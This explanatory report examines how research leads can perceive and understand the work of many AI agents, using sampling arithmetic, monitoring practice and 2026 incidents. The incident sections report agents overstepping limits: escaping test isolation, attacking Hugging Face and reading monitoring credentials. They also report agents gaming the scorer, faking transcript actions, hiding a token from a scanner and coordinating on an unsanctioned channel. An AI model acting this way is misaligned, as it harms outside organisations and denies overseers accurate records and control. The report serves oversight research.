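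A laboratory can at least record whether anyone looked at an experiment's output. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing what AI systems produce. They acknowledge that it does not measure mental effort, so a researcher may have a log open for an hour and read very little of it.

For most of the 200 runs, the lead can look up the details in a minute rather than keep them in her head, but she needs some way of knowing which runs to look up.

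### Reading and sampling 200 runs

Reading everything is the simplest way to know what is happening, but it takes a lot of time. If a careful look at one run takes 15 minutes, a lead with 200 runs a week needs 50 hours to read them all, or 100 if her agents double their output. Even 50 hours is more than a full working week, without counting the time she spends in meetings and choosing the next experiments.

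Anthropic has already met a version of this problem with code. According to The Next Web, the company describes its shortage of human code review as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. For example, if writing a change takes four hours and reviewing it takes one, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total from five hours to 1.4. Even faster agents could then save at most another 0.4 hours, so the obvious way to save more time is to review less.

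The lead might therefore read a random sample. Suppose that 2 of the 200 runs went out of scope, meaning that an agent did something outside its task, and that she reads 20 runs, which takes five hours. The chance that her sample misses both is:

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) ≈ 0.81

So the sample contains at least one of them about 19% of the time. For a 50% chance, she would need to read 59 runs, which takes almost 15 hours. For a 95% chance, she would need to read 155 runs, which takes nearly 39 hours, so sampling would save her little time.

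These figures also hold only if she recognises every out-of-scope run she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding one in a sample of 20 falls to about 10%.

Sampling works much better for catching a problem that recurs. If 2 of each week's 200 runs go out of scope, a weekly sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them within ten weeks. The lead could use sampling to learn roughly how often her agents go out of scope, but she shouldn't rely on it to stop a single harmful run.

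The supervisor can improve her odds of catching an out-of-scope run by sampling from the runs where trouble is more likely. If only 40 of the 200 runs can reach the wider network, and both out-of-scope runs are among them, a sample of 20 drawn from those 40 will include at least one of the two about 76% of the time. This requires an accurate record of which runs can reach the wider network, and it leaves the other 160 runs unread. Like any sampling scheme, it also misses runs that aren't on the list.

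Chan and colleagues suggest that a company look back at random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of how training runs were monitored, and check them for defects. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, the kind of review, and whether any defect was found before or after the work went into use. Over time, these records could show the lead whether she was finding anything in her 15 minutes per run. The method would work best for code, because people disagree more about what counts as a defect in an analysis.

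### Supervision by exception

At this scale, most supervisors will end up supervising by exception, which means that software monitors the runs and people see only what it flags. They will then assume that a run with no alerts is fine, which is safe only if the monitor covers that run, can detect whatever has gone wrong and is working. Supervisors should therefore be able to see when the monitor last checked each run, because otherwise they can't tell a crashed monitor from one that has found no problems.

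Alerts also have to be few enough for people to take seriously. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of out-of-scope runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 2 of a week's 200 runs are out of scope, it flags about 12 (2 × 0.9 + 198 × 0.05 = 11.7), and about 10 of those are false alarms. The lead can read the flagged runs in three hours, instead of spending 50 on all 200, but after a few months of mostly false alarms she may start to dismiss alerts at a glance. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms at the risk of missing more out-of-scope runs.

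An alert has to arrive while somebody can still act on it and show the events that led to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split an access token into two fragments and rejoined them when its program ran, so that a security scanner would not recognise the token. A person who saw only one of those steps might well have approved that step.

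Alerts tied to errors and failed tasks would miss some of the most important cases. In its explanation of Boris Cherny's five steps of AI adoption, the blog Rentier Digital describes an agent that found a more efficient way to finish its task by going through a different account. In a single code change, the agent removed an isolation between accounts that had been in place for months. Because the task succeeded, a dashboard of failures would have shown nothing. A supervisor needs an alert when an agent's access changes, whether or not the work is going well.

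Evidence on how people move towards supervision by exception comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public programming interface. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

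Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and it suggests that people who stop approving every step may still be paying attention. But the study compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The rise in interruptions is also small, since experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns.

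People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A person notices these problems while watching a session. Experienced users' behaviour is reassuring because they watch their sessions, but a lead with 40 agents can't watch them all.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better results probably explain part of that fall, but the intervention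 count alone doesn't show whether the agents needed less correction or people noticed less.

Agents can raise exceptions themselves by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to The Decoder, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These questions help a supervisor, but they cover only what the agent is unsure about. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

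### What the laboratories have published about their coverage

OpenAI has described its monitoring in more detail than its records of runs. Its first large monitoring system covered internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of sequences of actions in five months and that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level of severity. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

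In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it had added for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect the actions taken so far in these sessions. OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of earlier misbehaviour, and says that it caught considerably more than before and that everything it missed was low in severity. The company has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

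The August report acknowledges that monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than on research workloads, which are the ones that supervisors of automated research most need to see. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot rule out a real problem within a further 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the monitor flags a problem, even if staff meet both targets.

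Mint reported figures from Anthropic's September 2026 measures: people see about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, or one in 2,000. The figures do not include the share of all agent activity that the system reads, which a supervisor would need in order to interpret an absence of alerts. Fifty transcripts a week is about seven a day, and OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months also come to about seven a day. The categories differ, so the match may be a coincidence, or the number of cases people see may depend as much on how many they have time to review as on how many deserve attention.

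The table below compares this published practice with the perception requirements. "Not disclosed" means neither company appears to have described such a record publicly.

| Requirement | Published support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List of runs and agents | Partly supported | Anthropic counts the agents on its most-used platform. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type |
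| Who or what started each | Partly supported | OpenAI's monitor can alert a session's user. Neither company describes a record of delegation from agent to agent |
| Goal, code version and data | Not disclosed | |
| Compute | Partly supported | Anthropic has published the share that went to safety work in one sample week, but no breakdown by run |
| Permissions and network reach | Partly supported | OpenAI is limiting outside connections to approved destinations and setting a common baseline for monitoring access and network activity. Neither company has published a permission list |
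| Messages to other agents | Partly supported | OpenAI has an official tool, and its reviews of past reasoning found unofficial channels |
| Status and actions so far | Supported for some work | OpenAI's users can inspect long-running sessions |
| Failures and age of each run | Not disclosed | |

All of these entries rest on the companies' own accounts, and several rest on plans or on work that OpenAI had only begun in August. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A company may therefore keep records that it has not described publicly. Companies also have reasons not to disclose them. Chan and colleagues point out that permission lists can reveal vulnerabilities and that compute records can reveal a company's resources and productivity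 to its competitors. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for compute records.

The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have described publicly helps a security team more than a research lead. The monitors look for deception, stolen data and attempts to get around safeguards, and they send what they find to people who can stop it. A lead who has to approve a change to the training recipe needs more routine information, such as how many variants the agents tried, which runs failed, and exactly which code and data produced the best variant. Researchers have long used software that records these details, so both companies probably have much of this information. Neither appears to have said whether its research leads see it before they decide.

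## What did the incidents of 2026 show about what supervisors could see?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The companies and outside investigators later published accounts of what the agents had done and when people noticed. These accounts let readers compare what was on record with what supervisors knew. In the best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the company stopped the agents.

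### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. However, they could install software from an internal server called Artifactory, and they found they could also leave messages for each other there.

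According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May, two months before the attack, asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, about six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

The alert of 27 June came from a tool that detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

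Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrative control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version, which incidentally cleared the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access and a new board.

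### How the two companies worked out what had happened

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it first. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but did not know which model the system used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement about the intrusion.

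OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read a store of secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

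On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its records. Hugging Face had seen the damage but did not know whose agents had done it, and OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them with the damage until the two companies compared what they had.

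### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

One team saw the message board in late May and responders found it in June, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about it or grasp why messages between agents mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. In Endsley's terms, the team lacked situation awareness because the people who needed the information didn't have it.

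The responders on 27 June had most of the relevant facts but misjudged them. OpenAI's published accounts do not explain why. A plausible explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an agent scanning a network could look like part of the test. To see the problem, a responder had to know where the test was meant to end and recognise that the agents had gone beyond it.

On 5 July, OpenAI focused its response on the server. It removed the credentials it had shared with the agents, blocked the known flaw and reported the flaw to the server's maker. These repairs were sensible, but the agents were still just as inclined to look for a way out. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and on 8 July another attempt succeeded. Somebody needed to use projection before restarting the evaluations, by asking what the agents would try once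 their old route was closed.

The agents' written reasoning would have helped, but nobody was reading it at the time. OpenAI had software that monitored chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), but it did not run on these evaluations. The agents often wrote frankly about what they were doing. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and another described its actions as "arguably unauthorized".

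OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. For its review of the incident, however, the company had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to detect these particular behaviours. The monitor may do worse on attacks its designers haven't studied.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common. OpenAI measured both trends only after the attack. A supervisor who had seen them in June would have had good reason to expect similar behaviour in the July evaluations, though she could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

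Dekker's warning about hindsight applies to the published timeline, which lists the signals that turned out to matter and omits whatever else the responders were dealing with. It therefore can't show how hard the signals were to recognise at the time. OpenAI itself says some of them should have led to an earlier response.

### What METR's investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

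Within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents using it were taking part in the attack. A supervisor who checked the board once a day could have seen a few requests for help one evening and a large organised project the next.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So Wijk and colleagues gave much of the work to AI agents and used around $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript.

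Those agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators also worried that the agents described the attackers too charitably. The investigators spot-checked what they could but often had to rely on the agents' judgement. They still think they could not have done the investigation in the time available without the agents.

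The investigators sometimes misread the evidence. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent, PHASEONE[big], had coordinated hundreds of others, so the mistake could have led them to miss an important part of how the group worked.

Wijk and colleagues also understood the agents' motives differently from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents wanted to know this because they believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, though OpenAI's version made no such check. A supervisor who thought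 the agents wanted answers might protect the answer files and leave the scorer exposed.

Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, an agent had faked actions, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The faked actions the investigators found were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at human readers. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors read. Both accounts can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but a supervisor would need to know which record she was reading.

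### Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, dating back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment that was run by a third party and connected to the internet.

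Anthropic found the incidents by reading old transcripts. It began this review after OpenAI's announcement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The company checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

Random sampling works badly for such rare cases. Anthropic would have had to read about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance of including at least one of the six. Searching for signs of internet access is far more practical, but someone has to suspect that the access exists before running the search. The supervisors were apparently wrong about what the test environment could reach, so they had little reason to look.

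In one of the incidents, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed publicly available for about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*.

### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Better monitoring could have alerted the company sooner, but the delay between learning of the access and reporting it depended on what people did once they knew.

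The same distinction applies to the German wiki that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not directly answer the claim about executives. If the employees' account is right, people inside the company had noticed the problem, but outside supervisors and the public couldn't learn of it from OpenAI.

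### Missing, unread and misread data

The table compares the cases whose dates are clear enough. The delay runs from the start of the incident to when the people named recognised it.

| Incident | Start | First available signal | Human recognition | Delay | Who noticed | Level that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | The first note on the server, 12 May | Late May; 27 June; by 20 July | About 2 weeks; 6½ weeks; up to 10 weeks | An internal team; on-call responders; incident leaders | Comprehension on 27 June, projection before the restart on 7 July |
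| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Posts seeking material from Hugging Face, 8 July | By 13 July; 20 July | 2 days; 9 days | Hugging Face; OpenAI's responders | Perception at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | Transcripts of the affected runs | Between 21 and 30 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic's reviewers, after OpenAI's announcement | Perception |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | August | About 6 to 11 weeks | OpenAI | Probably perception |

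Missing data caused some of the difficulty. The transcripts that METR's investigators used had no timestamps for individual actions, and most lacked some of the agent's activity. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had transcripts that showed what their agents were doing, so missing records do not explain most of the delay at either company.

Data that nobody read explains more of what supervisors missed. This data includes the agents' reasoning during the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's transcripts from April onwards. In these cases, the supervisors failed at perception even though the facts had been recorded.

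On 27 June, by contrast, people read the data and misjudged it. A faster alert that day would only have given the same responders the same facts sooner. They needed to know what the test permitted and what the agents might do next, and they needed a way to find out that another team had seen the same behaviour in May.

These delays come only from incidents that someone discovered, so the true average delay could be much longer. The reports also don't show how often staff read an alert correctly, so the cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. The table leaves out many known incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

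The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents also occurred in security evaluations, where companies remove safeguards and ask agents to hack. Agents in an ordinary research pipeline have fewer reasons to break into things. But the first message on OpenAI's board came from a training run in which an agent was looking for a protein database file. Four days earlier, an agent working on a spreadsheet had tried to break out through the same server. Supervisors of ordinary research can therefore face similar behaviour, even if it leads to a serious attack less often.

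### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most direct response addresses the problem of unread data by extending chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations. Monitoring is now compulsory in both whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools. For the more powerful Astra-class models, it is also compulsory for other work with tools. This addresses the failure of perception in July, provided the monitors recognise new kinds of misbehaviour and the agents keep reasoning openly.

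The company is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It wants the rules to cover unauthorised coordination between agents, among other behaviours. If such a rule had existed in May, the team that noticed the board should have reported it to people who could act. The rules would help most when one part of the company has information that another part needs.

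Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The alert on 27 June was genuine, but the responders judged that the run could continue. With the new rule, they would no longer need to understand the full significance of such an alert before pausing. However, the rule helps only if an automated system or a person judges the alert to be severe enough.

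Other measures reduce how much supervisors need to notice. OpenAI is isolating risky work more strictly and eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. These controls can stop an attack when people are too slow, but supervisors can't learn from them why the agents attempted it.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated with METR and the security company Irregular. Its planned changes included stronger containment, wider transcript monitoring and more oversight of external test environments, according to The National CIO Review. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic had added real-time monitoring by September. This could shorten a delay of months, since a person might see an affected transcript while the test was still running. Closer oversight of test environments would address the original mistake more directly, and the most direct remedy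 would be to check before each evaluation that the environment can't reach the internet.

The companies have done less to improve projection directly. OpenAI is setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training, which could lead it to act on a rising trend before the next evaluation. It also now requires a review before it restarts affected work. On 7 July, reviewers would have needed to check that the server was repaired and predict how the agents would respond to the repair. OpenAI has not said what evidence reviewers need before approving a restart.

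## What must a supervisor understand about why an experiment was chosen?

OpenAI's responders on 27 June knew what the agents were doing but misjudged what it meant, which is a failure of comprehension. A research lead can have the same problem with an experiment that breaks no rules. She may know which agent started a run, what code it used and how it scored, and still not know whether the run was worth doing or what its score shows.

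### What the lead has to understand

The supervisor should first know what question an experiment is meant to answer, because a run can finish successfully without answering it. For example, an agent that set out to learn whether a new grader reduces guessing may report that accuracy rose, which doesn't show whether guessing fell.

The supervisor also needs to know which alternatives the agent rejected and what evidence led it to this choice. She can judge whether an experiment is a good use of computing power only by comparing it with the others the laboratory could have run. She also needs to know how the agent rejected the alternatives, because a careful test, a quick test and a guess deserve different amounts of trust.

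A proxy metric is a score that stands in for what the researchers want. Agents work to raise it, so where the score differs from the real aim, the training recipe can end up fitting the score instead. The lead can ask a person who set the metric what it leaves out. But if an agent set it, or changed it after seeing early results, a good score may show only that the agent found a test it could pass.

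The lead should be able to name a result that would have changed the decision. If no result could have changed it, the run wasn't a test. Somebody has to write that result down before the run starts, because almost any number is easy to explain afterwards. The lead also has to know how the result relates to the programme's goal. A gain on short maths problems may mean little to a programme trying to make a model reliable over days of work.

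### A decision record for one run

A decision record stores what somebody chose, on what evidence and over which alternatives, and who made the choice. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), which deals with automated laboratory instruments, proposes a compact version. Its fields include the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the uncertainty, the action selected, any human override and the outcome. A record for one run in the invented 40-agent example might look like this:

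| Field | Entry for run 137 |
|---|---|
| Question | Does partial credit for correct steps help the model solve hard maths problems? |
| Who chose it | Agent 12 proposed and started the run under the lead's standing permission. No person approved it individually |
| Alternatives rejected | More hard problems (over this week's computing quota); longer training (no gain in two earlier runs); a better answer checker (not tested, because the agent expected little from it) |
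| Evidence for the choice | In 120 of 300 failed attempts, the model went wrong only in the last few steps |
| Proxy metric | Accuracy on 5,000 maths problems. The lead chose this test in March, and agents can't edit it |
| Result that would change the decision | Written before the run: drop the change if three fresh repeats on unused problems gain less than 0.5 points on average |
| Result so far | A gain of 1.1 points in one run, the best of the week's 200 |
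| Bearing on the goal | Could help on long problems, but might reward solutions that look careful and end in a wrong answer. Nobody has checked |
| Decision | Not merged. The lead ordered the three repeats and will read 30 of the model's solutions |

The lead can see from the record that the agent never tested a better answer checker. If the current checker marks some correct answers as wrong, partial credit may only be making up for that fault, and fixing the checker would be the better change.

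Ordinary logs rarely record why an experiment was chosen. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that a conventional record can show that one task used another's output, but not why the work took that path. *Atlas* (2026), on long agent sessions, notes that a log lists choices in sequence and researchers must work out how they relate. The paper recommends a branching display of the directions an agent pursued, rejected or put off.

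Reconstructing the reasons for an experiment later is unreliable. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system's saved states cannot in general reveal the reasoning behind them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed microscope sessions from instrument records but could not fully recover the reasons for decisions. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a seven-month audit of a notebook that both people and agents used. The reason for choosing one curve fit out of several as the official one survived only in the free text of a single study.

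A full record for each of 200 runs would be too much to read. *Beyond FAIR Data* recommends that people record consequential choices and let software log routine steps, because one decision can redirect a project, while a script can make thousands of measurements without a new decision. The lead's 200 runs might come from 15 decisions, one of which might be to try partial credit in a dozen forms. At ten minutes each, she could read all 15 records in two and a half hours.

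It also matters who fills in the record. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports on four attempts at autonomous research in which the researchers told agents to log their technical choices "including rationale", so the log was the agents' own account. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant in which separate software records each tool the agent uses and each file it reads or writes. Such software could reliably count the variants an agent tried, but it can't observe why the agent preferred one. A laboratory would probably want software to record the facts, the agent to give its reasons, and a person to sign the decision.

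### Why a good score is not yet a reason

Run 137 gained 1.1 points, which looks like a good reason to merge the change. Suppose, however, that none of the week's 200 changes has any real effect, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Most of the changes will then appear to gain or lose a few tenths of a point. But the lead looks at the best one, and the highest of 200 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean:

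0.4 × 2.75 = 1.1 points

So she should expect the best of 200 useless changes to show a gain of 1.1 points. If run 137 had been the only experiment, chance would have produced a gain that large only about three times in 1,000.

The multiplier depends on how many changes the agents tried. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of ten useless changes would appear to gain about 0.6 points, and the best of 1,000 about 1.3. A lead who learned what counts as a big gain when her team ran ten experiments at a time would be too easily impressed by her agents' best results.

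To recognise a change that won by luck, a supervisor has to know how many changes the agents tried, including those they abandoned. She also has to know how much scores vary by chance, which she can estimate by running the unchanged recipe several times. Finally, she has to know whether the reported score is the one used to pick the winner. If it is, she needs a new measurement.

The record for run 137 specifies three fresh repeats. Averaging three runs cuts the noise to about 0.23 points (0.4 ÷ √3), so a useless change would reach the 0.5-point threshold only about 1.5% of the time. But if the supervisor gave the top 20 changes the same test and all were useless, the chance that at least one passed would be about 26%, so she has to count the retests as well.

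The repeats should also use new problems. An agent may have picked a change partly because it happens to suit the 5,000 test problems, and the change will keep that advantage whenever it is scored on them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large this effect can be. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test items, and repeat. They then scored the resulting instructions on 600 items that the loops had not used for selection.

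With 16 test items, the loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the unused items; with 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. On a task called Banking77, loops with 16 items reported gains averaging 12.5 points, but their accuracy on the unused items fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Someone who read only those loops' own scores would have wrongly concluded that they were steadily improving.

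Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whatever scored highest. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items worked better and removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. The lead therefore needs the margin of error as well as the new score. These loops edited instructions, not training recipes, so the exact figures won't apply to her programme.

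The 1.1-point calculation assumes that the noise in each change's score is independent. If agents score every change on the same problems, an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one change to win. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found that with a fixed number of test items, testing changes on shared items overstates the winner's score markedly less than testing them on separate ones. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that selects machine-learning models automatically, found an actual bias of 0.27 points, while a common formula gave an upper bound of 1.30. The gap is partly due to the two figures measuring slightly different things. The 0.4 points in the lead's calculation should therefore cover only the noise that differs between changes. If she includes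 shared noise, she may dismiss a real improvement.

Even if the gain holds up under these checks, it is only a gain on the proxy metric. Partial credit might raise accuracy but also teach the model to pad its solutions with plausible steps. More repeats would confirm the gain without revealing the padding, so the lead plans to read 30 solutions.

### What agents now decide

A lead who chooses an experiment herself usually knows why she chose it. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of how a team developed an AI model with heavy use of agents, provides some evidence on how often people still make such choices. It draws on 769 task records from 56 participants. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals and scope and in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters. For methods and parameters, AI made the final choice in 9.2% of decisions, and in 55.4% AI proposed the option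 and a person selected it.

These figures are participants' own reports of who chose, and they don't measure how well that person understood the choice. For example, someone who picks from an agent's three suggestions doesn't see a fourth that the agent dropped. The work behind each choice also grew. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks.

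Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In these sessions it identified 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

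Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of moment is. If the researcher's choice could have been better at a quarter of all moments and was strong at the rest, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with rates of 64% and 20% about 31% of the time (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20). A supervisor usually can't tell which kind of moment she is in, so the 64% rate doesn't justify deferring to the agent, and she has to look at its reasons.

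Anthropic's agents have also run a whole safety project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

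The agents were very good at raising the score, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lead who knew only the 97% figure would have expected too much of the agents' method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no fixed score to improve. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

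The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. They failed mainly at choosing between ideas. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other used artificial data to rule out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

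Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. An honest decision record can therefore describe a bad decision. A lead who read that an agent had "tested and rejected six alternatives" might be reassured if she didn't know how weak the tests were. The agents also got plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, but mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

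This evidence is limited because it covers only two questions, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

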